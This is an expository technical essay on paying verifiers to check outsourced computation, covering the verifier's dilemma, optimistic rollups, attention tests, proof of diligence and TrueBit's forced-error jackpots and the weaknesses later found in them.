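If B is greater than v, then whatever the two sides choose, one of them will want to switch. If the worker is honest, the verifier would rather not check. If the verifier doesn't check, the worker would rather cheat. If the worker cheats, the verifier would rather check, and if the verifier checks, the worker would rather be honest. The game therefore has no equilibrium in pure strategies, where each side makes a definite choice.

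It does have a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides choose at random. If the worker cheats with probability x, checking earns the verifier xB − v on average and not checking earns 0. The two are equal when

x = v/B.

If the verifier checks with probability y, cheating earns the worker (1 − y)G − yD, which equals the 0 it gets from honesty when

y = G/(G + D).

With v = 1, B = 1,000, G = 10,000 and D = 2,000, the worker cheats on one claim in 1,000 and the verifier checks 83% of claims. The verifier misses a sixth of the false claims, so one claim in 6,000 is both false and accepted. At these rates, the bounties on average just cover the cost of checking. If cheating became rarer, checking would lose money, and the verifier would check less until cheating paid again.

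The cheating rate, v/B, doesn't depend on the deposit, D, so raising the deposit while the bounty stays the same doesn't change how often the worker cheats. But the verifier checks less often, so more false claims get through. In the table below, a tenfold increase in the deposit alone makes accepted false claims four times as common. If the bounty is half of the deposit, a larger deposit reduces both cheating and accepted false claims.

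| Deposit | Bounty | False claims | Claims checked | False and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 83% | 1 in 6,000 |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 33% | 1 in 1,500 |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 33% | 1 in 15,000 |
| 200,000 | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 1 in 105,000 |

As Reitwiessner noted, the bounty must be smaller than the deposit, or a cheating worker could challenge itself at no cost. If the bounty is half the deposit, a worker who challenges itself still loses the other half. But it also takes the bounty from the honest verifier, and if verifiers expect cheats to challenge first every time, they have no reason to check. *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (2025) examines whether a protocol can deter cheats who challenge themselves while ensuring that honest challengers don't lose money.

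Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) prove in *It Takes Two* that no payment rule can make honest work and honest checking a pure equilibrium if checking costs anything, verifiers report only "success" or "fail", and honest work always passes. When every worker is honest, a verifier knows the right report is "success" and can submit it without checking. A remedy must change one of these conditions. TrueBit has workers submit some wrong answers on purpose, so that "success" is not always the right report. Attention tests and proofs of diligence instead require the verifier to report something it cannot guess.

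### Two models of optimistic rollups

Optimistic rollups depend heavily on voluntary checking. They process transactions outside a blockchain and accept each claimed result unless someone disputes it within a set period, usually seven days.

Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, adds blind challenges to the two-player game. A verifier can pay to find out whether a claim is true, or challenge it without checking. Challengers must also lock up a deposit, which they lose if the claim was true. A successful challenger receives half of the worker's deposit, and the rollup destroys the other half. If checking is free, the worker is honest and nobody challenges, but this outcome is no longer stable once checking has a cost.

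In Landis's example, both deposits are the same size, a check costs 1/24 of a deposit, and a successful fraud gains 24 deposits. In the published solution, the worker cheats about 30% of the time, but this solution mistakenly sets the verifier's average payoff to zero instead of making the verifier's options equally good. At that cheating rate, a verifier would gain 0.11 of a deposit by checking and lose 0.55 by challenging without checking, so it would always check. In the corrected equilibrium, the worker cheats one time in 12 and the verifier checks 24 times in 25, matching v/B and G/(G + D). The verifier never challenges without checking, and one claim in 300 is false and gets through. The correction doesn't change Landis's main conclusion that a worker who is always honest and a verifier who always checks cannot be in equilibrium.

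Landis also considers having a smart contract check claims at random. In the example, it would have to check more than 96% of them to deter fraud, so random checking would save almost nothing. The rate is so high because a rollup's worker can steal the money users keep in the rollup, while a lazy contractor saves only the cost of computing. Another proposal is to hide rewards, or "Easter eggs", that a verifier can find only by doing the check. If their average value is at least the cost of checking, verifiers have a reason to check honest work too.

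*Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) also requires verifiers to put down a deposit, L, which they lose if a false claim goes through unnoticed. This lowers the cheating rate from v/B to v/(B + L). For simplicity, the paper assumes that a successful verifier receives the worker's whole deposit and that nobody is both a worker and a verifier.

In one example, a rollup holds $1 billion, a check costs $1, the worker deposits $1 million, and the verifier deposits $100,000. With one verifier, about one claim in 1.1 billion is false and accepted. The average loss is 91 cents per claim, which is less than the cost of a check, though a single successful fraud would take the whole $1 billion.

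Adding verifiers makes failures more likely. Verifiers who catch the same false claim share the bounty, so each of them checks less often. The probability that at least one of them checks stays at G/(G + D), or 99.9%, regardless of the number of verifiers. But together they do more checks per claim. Bounties have to pay for nearly all of these checks, so cheating must be more common for checking to break even.

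| Verifiers | Chance that each one checks | Checks per claim | False claims per million | False and accepted per billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 97% | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 82% | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 44% | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.2 |

Fining verifiers who miss an error that others catch helps a little. With a fine of $100,000, the failure rate for 12 verifiers falls to 3.4 per billion. (The paper gives 3.4 per million, which is the rate of false claims that verifiers catch.) Mamageishvili and Felten conclude that a rollup should have as few verifiers as possible, but more than one, because if a sole verifier went offline, nobody would be left to check. If two of the 12 go offline without warning, failures become about three times as likely.

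Outsiders without deposits are a poor substitute for verifiers who have them. If one verifier has a deposit and another doesn't, the one without never checks, because it has less to lose and can collect a bounty only when the other has missed something. Even verifiers who all face the same costs may not share the work equally. *Games in Public Announcement* (2024) describes equilibria in which some verifiers check part of the time and the rest never do.

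These models cover only people who want bounties. Landis notes that a rollup's frequent users may check claims to protect their own money, and that running a verifier's software also gives traders and application developers data they need. Mamageishvili and Felten expect real systems to be safer than their equilibrium because some participants are altruistic or care about their reputations.

### Random attention tests

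Mamageishvili and Felten propose paying verifiers for checking true claims as well. Because it is hard to know who has checked, they use an attention test in which only a verifier that knows the result of the computation can tell whether it has to respond.

1. The worker announces the task but withholds its answer, or publishes only a hash of it.
2. Each verifier computes the answer and hashes it together with a secret number that only that verifier and the worker can calculate.
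3. If the hash falls below a set threshold, the verifier must post a short message on the blockchain. Otherwise it must stay silent.
4. The worker can later prove to a smart contract that a verifier responded wrongly. The contract takes the verifier's deposit, gives half to the worker and destroys the rest.

Let a be the probability that a verifier has to respond, w the payment for a correct response, m the cost of posting it and L the fine for failing to respond. Checking earns a(w − m) − v on average, and staying idle earns −aL. Checking therefore pays more if

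a > v/(w − m + L).

Every verifier then checks every claim, and no false claim gets through. The payments must also cover the cost of checking and the interest lost on the deposit, or nobody will sign up. The cheapest arrangement has no deposit and pays large prizes very rarely. With v = 1, m = 0.5 and w = 1,000, a response rate just above 0.1% is enough, and the average payment is barely more than 1 per claim. In practice, the size of the prize depends on how much the protocol can pay at once.

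The test proves only that a verifier knew the answer, which it could have got from another verifier or from the worker. The test also relies on the worker to report idle verifiers. A worker who hopes to cheat later may prefer not to report them, even though this means giving up half of their deposits.

*Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025) proposes a simpler test that a smart contract runs. The worker posts the Merkle root of the rollup's new state as usual. The contract uses this root and recent blockchain data to decide whether to hold a test and which verifier to test. That verifier has until a deadline to send the two hashes directly below the root. The contract hashes them together, and a dispute starts if the result doesn't match the root. The contract fines a verifier who doesn't reply.

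Suppose that for each root, the contract tests one of N verifiers with probability a. Checking is then worth its cost to a verifier when v ≤ aL/N, where v is the cost of checking one root and L is the fine for failing a test. Lee assumes that running a verifier costs $600 a month and that the worker posts a root every ten minutes, so checking costs about $0.139 per root. With ten verifiers and a fine of $498, the contract needs to test only 0.28% of roots, or about one every two and a half days. Each verifier then faces a test about once every 25 days. (Lee's figure of 75 days corresponds to a monthly cost of $200.) Doubling the number of verifiers would require twice as many tests or twice the fine to keep the same incentive.

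Copying is even easier here than in Mamageishvili and Felten's test, because the contract requests two hashes after the root is public, and the correct hashes are the same for everyone. An idle verifier can wait until the contract selects it, then get the hashes from any computer that has processed the transactions. If they come from a cheating worker, they will match the false root, and the verifier will pass the test without noticing the fraud.

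Lee shows that the incentives still work even if a cheating worker can prevent tests of its false roots, because verifiers must decide whether to pay attention before they know which roots are false. But if the worker could prevent tests of honest roots too, idle verifiers would never face a fine. Lee also acknowledges that a verifier who follows the rollup correctly may still be unable to submit a valid challenge, for example because its software is misconfigured.

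### Proof of diligence

To give a proof of diligence, a verifier must provide evidence of the computation itself, not just its result. In *Proof of Diligence* (Sheng, Rana and colleagues, 2024), verifiers must execute all the transactions and build a Merkle tree over the intermediate states. They feed the tree's root and the final result into a verifiable random function, which uses a secret key to produce a random-looking number and a proof that the key's owner calculated it correctly.

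A verifier whose number falls below a threshold can post it and claim a bounty. The others can check the number against their own record of the computation. Anyone who finds a false number can dispute it and earn a reward, and whoever loses the dispute forfeits their deposit. With ten equal verifiers, each has about a 20% chance of winning the bounty on each batch of transactions, so the bounty must be at least five times the cost of checking. With 100 verifiers, it must be at least 44 times that cost. The deposits must be much larger because they cover the cost of a dispute. If a dispute costs 100,000 times as much as a check, each verifier must deposit slightly more than the dispute would cost.

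Each verifier has its own key, so nobody can reuse another verifier's number. But the Merkle root that goes into the function is the same for everyone, so one verifier can do the computation and sell the root to the others for less than it would cost them to compute it. Sheng and colleagues show that this trade has no pure equilibrium, because a seller who supplies all the other verifiers could save the cost of computing by selling them a made-up root. The trade is risky but still possible, since buyers may know a seller they trust. A valid proof therefore shows that somebody did the computation, but not necessarily the verifier who posted it.

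If all the verifiers agree on the same made-up root, nobody is left to dispute it. Each of them then earns more than by working honestly, and they can enforce the agreement with side deposits, as in Dong and colleagues' Colluder's contract. To counter this, Sheng and colleagues reward the first verifier who secretly reports the agreement. In the example with ten verifiers, the reward must exceed about 120,000 times the cost of a check. The reporter still submits the made-up root, so the others cannot tell who reported them. But they can see that someone did, so destroying the side deposits after a report would weaken this reward, just as it weakens the Traitor's contract.

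Sheng and colleagues tested the system with ten operators watching trial versions of two rollups, Optimism and Base. Their software recorded the intermediate states of only the second-to-last block in each period, to avoid rerunning every transaction. The proofs therefore covered only a small part of the work. The software for raising alarms was not yet finished.

### Comparing verifiers' reports

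Peer prediction pays people according to how their reports compare with other people's, which is useful when nobody knows the right answer. The simplest version rewards agreement with the majority. In an example from *VeriLLM* (2025), a scheme for checking the output of language models, verifiers whose results fall in the main group earn 6 and the others lose 2. The analysis assumes that each verifier is more likely than not to be honest, independently of the rest. But if verifiers only have to say "success", they can all agree without checking anything.

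Zhao and colleagues therefore combine peer prediction with flags, which are features the system plants in some tasks for verifiers to find. The flags need not be errors, but the system must add them at a known rate. Suppose a tenth of tasks contain a flag, a check costs 1 and always finds any flag present, and two verifiers report without seeing each other's answers. Payments like these would make checking worthwhile.

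| This verifier's report | The other reports "no flag" | The other reports "flag" |
|---|---|---|
| No flag | 2 | −28 |
| Flag | −2 | 2 |

If the other verifier is honest, checking earns 2 − 1 = 1. Always reporting "no flag" loses 1 on average, because the penalty of 28 in a tenth of cases outweighs the payment of 2 in the rest. Always reporting "flag" loses 1.6. Zhao and colleagues prove that such payments exist under mild conditions, even when verifiers sometimes miss a flag. They extend the method to larger groups by comparing each verifier with all the others and averaging the payments.

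The scheme's weakness is that it assumes the other verifiers are honest. If both verifiers always report "no flag", each earns 2 without checking anything, twice the profit from honest work. In a large group with these payments, a lazy verifier earns more than an honest one once about 59% of the other verifiers are lazy. Zhao and colleagues design their payments to withstand a small share of colluding or malicious verifiers, but they assume that nobody controls many accounts. Matching reports are therefore evidence of checking only if most of the verifiers are independent and already honest.

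A client who can recompute a few tasks may do better to pay verifiers based on those checks alone, without also comparing their reports with each other. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) compares paying evaluators based only on random spot checks with a scheme that adds peer prediction. For every mechanism of the kind it examined, adding peer prediction required at least as many spot checks to make honest effort pay better than no effort. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) describes this as a potentially strong criticism of peer prediction wherever people can base their reports on a signal that takes little effort to get, instead of doing the work. Verifiers have such a signal whenever the worker publishes its answer before they report, because they can all copy it and agree.

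## How does TrueBit pay people to check?

TrueBit tests its verifiers by making some answers wrong on purpose. A client who can recompute a few tasks can use those as tests instead, but TrueBit relies on a smart contract, which can't recompute anything large. Teutsch and Reitwießner designed TrueBit for anonymous participants who want only money.

### Why TrueBit plants errors

A fee for each check would attract verifiers, but they could collect it without checking anything, and a higher fee would not change that. A bounty for each error found rewards real checks, but because of the verifier's dilemma, no finite bounty is enough to motivate checking if nobody cheats. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) also makes this point. Teutsch and Reitwießner therefore combine a bounty with a steady supply of errors, an idea they credit to the Ethereum developers Vitalik Buterin and Vlad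 Zamfir.

Let f be the share of tasks with a forced error and J the jackpot for finding one. As before, v is the cost of a check and B is the bounty for catching a worker who really cheats, which happens on a share x of tasks. Checking then earns, on average,

fJ + xB − v.

Without forced errors, verifiers lose money once x falls below v/B, so some cheating always remains. If fJ is at least v, checking pays even when no worker cheats.

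TrueBit has the worker plant the errors because the contract doesn't have the correct answers. Zhao and colleagues object that a decentralised system can't directly judge whether a verifier was right about a planted error. TrueBit's contract relies instead on a second answer from the worker, which verifiers can dispute.

### One task from start to finish

Suppose a task costs 1 to compute, and the client pays a tax of 500% of that cost to fund the checking.

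1. Workers and verifiers lock up deposits in the TrueBit contract. Each worker also picks a secret random string and publishes its hash.
2. The client posts the task, the deadlines and the minimum deposit. It pays a reward of at least 1 and a tax of 5. The contract holds the reward and puts the tax straight into a jackpot fund.
3. Workers bid for the task, and the miner of the next block chooses one by including its bid. If nobody bids, the client gets all its money back.
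4. The worker computes the task and publishes two hashes, one of the correct answer and one of an incorrect answer, without revealing which is which.
5. Ethereum's next block appears. The worker joins that block's hash to its secret string and hashes the result. If the output is below a set threshold, which happens once in 1,000 tasks on average, the worker must present the incorrect answer. Otherwise it must present the correct one. In both cases, it does so by pointing to one of its two hashes.
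6. Verifiers compute the task and compare their own hash with the worker's. A verifier who wants to challenge publishes the hash of an even number. Others may publish the hash of an odd number as a decoy. They all reveal their numbers after the deadline.
7. The worker reveals its secret string, and the contract checks whether the error was forced.

If there was no forced error and nobody has challenged the answer, the worker reveals it and collects the reward. If there was no forced error but someone has challenged, the two sides settle the dispute by bisection. The worker must defeat every challenger to be paid. If it loses to any, the client recovers its reward and tax.

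After a forced error, the worker reveals its other answer, and verifiers get more time to challenge that one. If nobody does, the client receives the second answer and the challengers share the jackpot. A forced error therefore delays the client's answer but doesn't make it wrong. The first answer needs no dispute, because the worker would be certain to lose.

After a forced error, the worker does not receive its usual reward, but Teutsch and Reitwießner expect it to challenge its own answer and take a share of the jackpot, which is worth far more.

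The second answer also stops a worker from faking a forced error. Without it, a worker who drew a forced error could present the correct answer, leaving verifiers nothing to dispute, then challenge itself and take the whole jackpot. The contract requires the two answers to differ, and the program has only one correct output, so a worker who has already presented that output must reveal a wrong second answer. A verifier who disputes the wrong answer can take part of the worker's deposit.

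TrueBit allows only one worker per task. If two workers submitted answers and only one had a forced error, anyone could see that the answers differed. An onlooker could then challenge both without computing anything, losing one deposit but winning a jackpot.

### Who knows about a forced error

The draw depends on the worker's secret string and the hash of a block created only after the worker commits. The table shows how knowledge of the result spreads.

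| Moment | Worker's string | Block hash | Who knows whether the error is forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client posts the task | Secret | Does not exist | Nobody |
| The worker commits to two answers | Secret | Does not exist | Nobody |
| The next block appears | Secret | Public | The worker |
| Verifiers commit to challenges | Secret | Public | The worker |
| The worker reveals its string | Public | Public | Everyone |

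If clients could predict the draw, they could design tasks that produced forced errors and claim the jackpots. If workers could predict it, they would accept only the tasks with forced errors. If verifiers knew the result before deciding whether to challenge, they would challenge only the forced errors, without checking anything.

Combining the secret string with the block hash hides the result from the worker until it has committed to its answers, and from verifiers until they have committed to their challenges. The worker chose the string, so it would know a result based on the string alone from the start, while verifiers could work out a result based only on the block hash because they can see it.

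A miner could also try to influence the draw by discarding its block and giving up the reward, but a miner who doesn't know the string can't tell which blocks lead to forced errors. The worker could tell the miner, but it has no reason to avoid a forced error that would win it a jackpot. The worker might want to cause one, but Teutsch and Reitwießner argue that this would rarely succeed because miners have little control over their block hashes.

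Workers and verifiers also have reasons to keep quiet. A worker who tells others about a forced error has to share the jackpot with more challengers. A verifier who challenges openly invites others to copy the challenge, so TrueBit hides challenges and allows decoys.

The incorrect answer has to look plausible too. Teutsch and Reitwießner say that any random answer works, because verifiers see only its hash. This is true for tasks with many possible answers, but if the answer can only be yes or no, anyone can hash both words and see that the worker's hash matches neither. For such a task, the worker should commit to both "yes" and "no".

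### The verifier's sum

A verifier who checks 1,000 tasks at a cost of 1 each spends 1,000 and finds one forced error on average. If it is the only challenger, the jackpot must therefore be at least

J = v/f = 1 ÷ (1/1,000) = 1,000.

The 2017 paper says that the jackpot should be at least fair pay for the task "times the forced error rate", but it should say "divided by". If fair pay is 1 and the forced error rate is 0.001, multiplying would give a jackpot of 0.001, or an average of one millionth per check. *Bootstrapping a stable computation token* (Teutsch, Mäkelä and Bakshi, 2019) correctly makes the jackpot proportional to the task's complexity divided by the error rate.

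The jackpot also grows in proportion to the amount of computation the task requires. If all jackpots were equal, verifiers would check easy tasks and ignore hard ones.

Rare jackpots make a verifier's income very uneven. A verifier has a 37% chance of finding no forced error in 1,000 checks, and still a 5% chance of finding none in 3,000. In *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (Koch and Reitwießner, 2018), one of TrueBit's designers calls this unpredictability TrueBit's main drawback. Koch and Reitwießner expect verifiers to form pools to share the risk, and propose replacing the jackpots with steady fees for several randomly chosen workers. The 2017 paper accepts that verifiers may need higher average pay than workers because their pay is so irregular.

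More frequent forced errors would make verifiers' income steadier, but Teutsch and Reitwießner worry that miners would then have more reason to interfere with the draw. Rare payouts also save on blockchain fees, because the contract doesn't have to pay verifiers after every task.

### Why the jackpot halves

To keep challengers from increasing their share by using several names, TrueBit reduces the jackpot as the number of challenges rises. If the contract split a fixed jackpot equally, someone facing one honest rival would receive half of it with one name and 90% with nine.

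Let Jₖ be the total paid when there are k challenges. A person who makes one of them receives Jₖ/k. If the same person adds another challenge under a second name, there are k + 1 challenges, two of them theirs, and they receive 2Jₖ₊₁/(k + 1). The second name brings no gain if

Jₖ₊₁/Jₖ ≤ (k + 1)/(2k).

The right side is 1 when k = 1, 0.75 when k = 2 and 0.55 when k = 10. It approaches 0.5 but never falls below it, so halving the total with each extra challenge works for any number of challengers. If a lone challenger receives J, then k challengers share

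J/2ᵏ⁻¹.

The rule also deters people from adding a third or later name, because each extra name increases their share of the challenges by a smaller proportion. (The published derivation uses the wrong denominator for a challenger's share, but correcting it gives the same rule.)

The paper states the rule in two incompatible ways. In the derivation, J/2ᵏ⁻¹ is the most that all the challengers can receive together, but in the protocol description, each challenger receives that amount. The table shows the difference for J = 4,000.

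| Challenges | Each receives, if the rule sets the total | Total paid | Each receives, if the rule sets each payment | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 333 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 125 | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |

Suppose there are two challengers and one of them adds a second name. If the rule sets the total payout, the cheat's income falls from 1,000 to 667. If it sets the payment to each name, the cheat's income stays at 2,000, while the honest challenger's falls from 2,000 to 1,000. The cheat would lose money only by adding a third name, which would reduce their income to 1,500.

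Later papers by both designers treat the rule as a limit on the total reward. Koch and Reitwießner explain that a person's total reward must fall if they add another account, and Teutsch and colleagues describe a total that halves with each extra verifier and is then split evenly. TrueBit's prototype code, published as *incentive layer*, instead paid half of the jackpot to the first challenger, a quarter to the second and so on, so a lone challenger could have raised their income from half of the jackpot to three quarters by adding a second account.

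### Sharing with the worker

A verifier who finds a forced error is rarely the only challenger, because the worker challenges too. With two challengers, the verifier must still receive 1,000 to break even. If the rule sets the total, the verifier receives half of J/2, or J/4, so

J/4 ≥ 1,000, which means J ≥ 4,000.

If the rule sets each payment, the verifier receives J/2, and J must be at least 2,000.

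In both cases, the contract pays out 2,000 for every thousand tasks, half of it to workers who already knew the answer was wrong. The client therefore pays an average of 2 per task for checking worth 1. The worker's share still has some use, because it gives the worker a reason to keep forced errors secret and not to help miners prevent them.

As the number of verifiers grows, the payouts rise steadily, but the J needed rises much faster. The next table assumes that the worker and a fixed number of verifiers challenge every forced error, and that each verifier just breaks even.

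| Verifiers per task | Total paid per forced error | Tax needed to cover it | J, if the rule sets the total | J, if the rule sets each payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 200% | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 300% | 12,000 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 400% | 32,000 | 8,000 |
| 6 | 7,000 | 700% | 448,000 | 64,000 |

More than one verifier per task is desirable because nobody assigns verifiers to tasks. Teutsch and Reitwießner recommend that verifiers choose tasks at random, so that a cheat can't predict which answers they will check. If there are V verifiers per task on average, the chance that nobody checks a particular task is about e⁻ⱽ, which is 37% when V is one, 5% when it is three and 0.7% when it is five. In their example, the tax supports six verifiers per task and an attacker controls one in six. That leaves five others, so a false answer has less than a 1% chance of going unnoticed.

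### The tax and the jackpot fund

Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that the tax would have to be between 500% and 5,000% of a task's cost, so the client would pay 6 to 51 times that cost in total. That is far more than paying two workers would cost, but less than having every Ethereum miner repeat the task. The estimate allows for workers and clients who claim shares of the jackpot, and for the extra pay that verifiers may want because their income is irregular. Teutsch and Reitwießner say the right rate must be found partly by experiment. The prototype used a 500% tax, the bottom of the range.

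The tax also discourages clients from submitting useless tasks to win jackpots. Suppose a client secretly acts as the worker and the only challenger on its own tasks. With J = 4,000 and a tax of 5, it wins an average of 4 per task, so it loses 1. With J = 448,000, it would win an average of 448 per task, far more than even the highest tax. It would then lose money only if enough other verifiers also challenged its forced errors and reduced its share.

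A jackpot can never exceed a third of the fund, so a single payout cannot empty it. For tasks costing 1, a jackpot of 4,000 needs a fund of at least 12,000. Supporting six verifiers per task would need more than 1.3 million if the one-third limit determines the total. TrueBit relies on a philanthropist to provide the first money, and taxes then keep the fund going.

The fund therefore limits how large a task TrueBit can handle safely. The paper sets the limit at the largest jackpot divided by the cost of one computing step, which again leaves out the error rate. With a fund of 12,000, this formula allows tasks costing up to 4,000. But a lone challenger would break even only on tasks costing up to 4, and a verifier who shares with the worker only on tasks costing up to 1.

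This limit shrinks with the fund. Three maximum payouts in a row with no new taxes would leave 30% of the fund. Teutsch and colleagues describe a "jackpot spiral", in which applications that depend on large tasks stop working, the token used to pay jackpots loses value, and still more tasks become too large. Their 2019 design avoids a fixed fund by creating new tokens whenever a verifier earns a reward.

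### How large the deposits must be

Deposits have to stop people from collecting jackpots without checking. Someone who challenges every answer will sometimes hit a forced error. If they share the jackpot only with the worker, they win 1,000 once in every 1,000 tasks and lose their deposit on the other 999. A deposit slightly above 1 is enough to make this unprofitable. The same calculation applies to a worker who submits nonsense on every task and waits for a forced error.

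Disputes require larger deposits, which Teutsch and Reitwießner set above the expected jackpot per task plus the cost of a dispute. The worker's deposit must also cover a refund of the client's tax. Suppose a dispute costs each side 20, the tax is 5 and each deposit is 60. If a challenger proves the worker's answer wrong and the error was not forced, the challengers receive at most 30 of the worker's deposit. Another 5 can be used to refund the tax, leaving at least 25 for the jackpot fund.

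The challengers get no more than half, so a worker who challenges its own false answer under another name still loses at least 30. In explaining the system's security, Teutsch and Reitwießner say the other half is "burned", or destroyed, but their protocol sends it to the jackpot fund. Destroying it is safer, because a cheat could win back money from the fund through later jackpots.

A verifier who wrongly challenges a correct answer also loses its deposit. Half compensates the worker for the dispute, and half goes to the fund. In the example, the worker receives 30 for a dispute that cost it 20. A worker who stages a false challenge against itself to delay a task loses the 30 that goes to the fund.

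The worker's deposit must be larger still if a false answer is valuable to someone. If the worker gains G when a false answer gets through, cheating pays unless

D ≥ G × e⁻ⱽ/(1 − e⁻ⱽ).

For G = 10,000, a deposit of 68 is enough if each task has an average of five verifiers, but an average of only one requires a deposit of about 5,820. A client can therefore get the same protection by paying a higher tax, which funds more verifiers, or by requiring a larger deposit from the worker.

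The contract can't measure how much a false answer is worth outside TrueBit, so no fixed deposit deters every attack. Even delaying an answer can be valuable. In one of Teutsch and Reitwießner's examples, a task's result determines who receives 1,000 ether by a certain time, and the worker's deposit is only 10 ether. The person who expects to lose the 1,000 could become the worker and submit a false answer just to delay the result. Teutsch and Reitwießner leave it to the client to demand a larger deposit in such cases. They also expect people with a lot of money at stake to check the answer themselves, regardless of the jackpot.

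## Which weaknesses were found in TrueBit, and what became of it?

Within months of TrueBit's first release, readers found ways around its incentives, and Teutsch and Reitwießner added fixes to their paper. Some attackers want to get a false answer accepted, and others to collect jackpots without checking anything.

### Driving verifiers away

The jackpot halves with each extra challenge, so an attacker who doesn't want the money can shrink it to almost nothing. The attacker checks tasks like any other verifier until it finds a forced error, then challenges it 100 times. Honest verifiers who found the same error receive very little, while the attacker gets its deposits back because its challenges were right. Once enough verifiers have given up, the attacker submits a false answer to a task of its own. Teutsch and colleagues later described a cheaper version, in which the attacker only has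 to announce convincingly that it will do this.

Teutsch and Reitwießner's defence is a default strategy in which verifiers pick tasks at random, as described earlier, and join only if the taxes can support one more. In their example, with six verifiers per task and an attacker who holds a sixth of the deposits, n open tasks have about 5n other verifiers. Each overlooks a given task with probability 1 − 1/n. The chance that they all overlook it is

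(1 − 1/n)⁵ⁿ < e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.67%,

so they catch a false answer more than 99% of the time, however many tasks are open.

The estimate depends on the attacker's share of the deposits. If the attacker holds half, only three other verifiers remain per task, and 5% of false answers get through. Teutsch and Reitwießner assume that the attacker's money is limited, since a rich enough attacker could fill the pool of verifiers and drive the others out. Six verifiers per task is also optimistic. The prototype's 500% tax supports four, by the break-even figures in the previous section. With four verifiers per task and an attacker who holds a sixth of the deposits, about 3.6% of false answers get through.

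The verifiers must also choose their tasks independently. If they form pools of five that each check one task and share the result, they make only n independent choices, and the chance of missing a false answer rises to about 37%. Koch and Reitwießner call TrueBit's inability to discourage pools one of its main problems.

The default strategy doesn't explain why verifiers would stay once their jackpots have vanished. In the example, the attacker's accounts can do about one check per task. By spreading those checks evenly, the attacker can find every forced error and dilute every jackpot, at a cost of about 1 per task. The 99% estimate therefore holds only if the attacker hasn't already driven verifiers away.

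### Early disclosure and two wrong answers

A worker learns before the verifiers do whether its error is forced. Zack Lawrence pointed out that the worker could then publish its secret string. In 999 cases out of 1,000, verifiers would see that there was no jackpot to win and might not bother to check. Under the repair, anyone who reports the string early receives half of the worker's deposit. The contract destroys the other half, discards the answers and selects a new worker.

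This deters a worker from publishing the string, but the worker could still prove that the string doesn't produce a forced error while keeping it secret, because some validity proofs hide the data they concern. The proof would cover only a couple of hashes, so producing it would take little computation. To close this gap, the rules would have to treat such a proof as a disclosure too.

Sina Habibian and Harley Swick found a problem with the second answer that a worker reveals after a forced error. If both the worker's answers are wrong, verifiers have little reason to challenge the second, because they have already won the jackpot. To fix this, each verifier secretly commits to challenging answer A, answer B or both before it knows which one the worker will present. A verifier that finds both wrong will name both, since naming only one could cost it the jackpot, and it must then dispute the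 second answer as well.

This repair works as long as someone checks the task. Even without it, the attack was expensive, because a worker can't predict forced errors and would lose its deposit on most attempts. But the new commitments show how many verifiers are watching a task, so an attacker could submit many commitments to deter other verifiers. Teutsch and Reitwießner therefore also hide which task each commitment concerns until the end.

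### Inflated jackpots and discarded blocks

A jackpot can be as large as a third of the fund. Clément Lesaege noticed that a cartel could dilute successive jackpots, let the unspent taxes accumulate, and then collect an unusually large prize. Suppose the fund starts at 12,000, and each task costs 1 and pays a tax of 5. If the cartel wipes out ten jackpots over 10,000 tasks, the fund grows to 62,000 and the largest possible jackpot rises from 4,000 to about 20,700.

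Teutsch and Reitwießner's remedy is to cap jackpots at a fixed amount and lock up any surplus until the next protocol upgrade. The cartel loses its prize, but it can still deprive verifiers of income, and whoever controls the upgrades decides what happens to the surplus.

Lesaege also described a worker who pays miners to discard blocks that don't produce a forced error. Let b be the reward that a miner gives up with each block, f the forced error rate and J the jackpot the worker would win. Each discarded block buys another draw, so the attack pays if

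fJ > b.

With one forced error per 1,000 tasks, the jackpot must be worth more than 1,000 block rewards. The worker also needs the cooperation of many miners, because any other miner can publish the next block and end the attempt. A worker with half of the network's mining power only doubles its chance of a forced error, to 0.2%. With 90%, the chance is about 1%.

The proposed fix is the penalty for early disclosure, since any miner who receives the worker's string could report it. But a worker who is also a miner knows the string and can discard its own blocks without disclosing it. Keeping jackpots below 1,000 block rewards would make both versions of the attack unprofitable.

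### Tasks that nobody else will check

A client can keep other workers and verifiers away by offering almost nothing for a difficult task, then take the job under another name and submit a false answer. TrueBit sets a minimum price per computing step to prevent this, but the contract has no access to market prices. Teutsch and Reitwießner planned to update the minimum by hand at first, which would have made TrueBit's operators a trusted third party.

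The 2019 design removes this role by using two tokens. One CPU token always pays for one computing step, while workers and verifiers earn TRU tokens at the median of the prices they quote. Anyone who thinks a quote is wrong can exchange tokens against that participant's deposit at the quoted price, less a fee of about 20%. Participants can therefore quote only about 20% away from the market price before it becomes costly for them. This repair is sound if enough people watch the quotes and can obtain both tokens.

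A fair price doesn't help if verifiers lack the data. The 2019 software accepted private tasks, which publish only a hash of their input. A client who keeps the input secret can act as the only worker and verifier, win any dispute and destroy the deposit of anyone who objects. Teutsch and colleagues also warn that such a client could keep doubling the size of its tasks until it hits a forced error, whose jackpot would more than repay everything it had spent. But a client with enough money for 20 doublings has only about a 2% chance of success, and if it fails, it will have paid for tasks worth more than a million times the first.

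### Several workers instead of forced errors

Koch and Reitwießner's 2018 redesign does without forced errors.

1. The client decides how many workers to pay, with a minimum of two. The contract picks them at random from the idle workers who have deposits.
2. Each worker runs the program and builds a Merkle tree over its states, mixing its own secret string into every leaf. The root determines which leaf the worker must open.
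3. Before the answers become public, anyone who can produce a worker's secret string takes half of its deposit.
4. The workers reveal their answers. If the answers match, each worker receives the same fee. If they differ, bisection settles the dispute. Outsiders can also challenge an answer.

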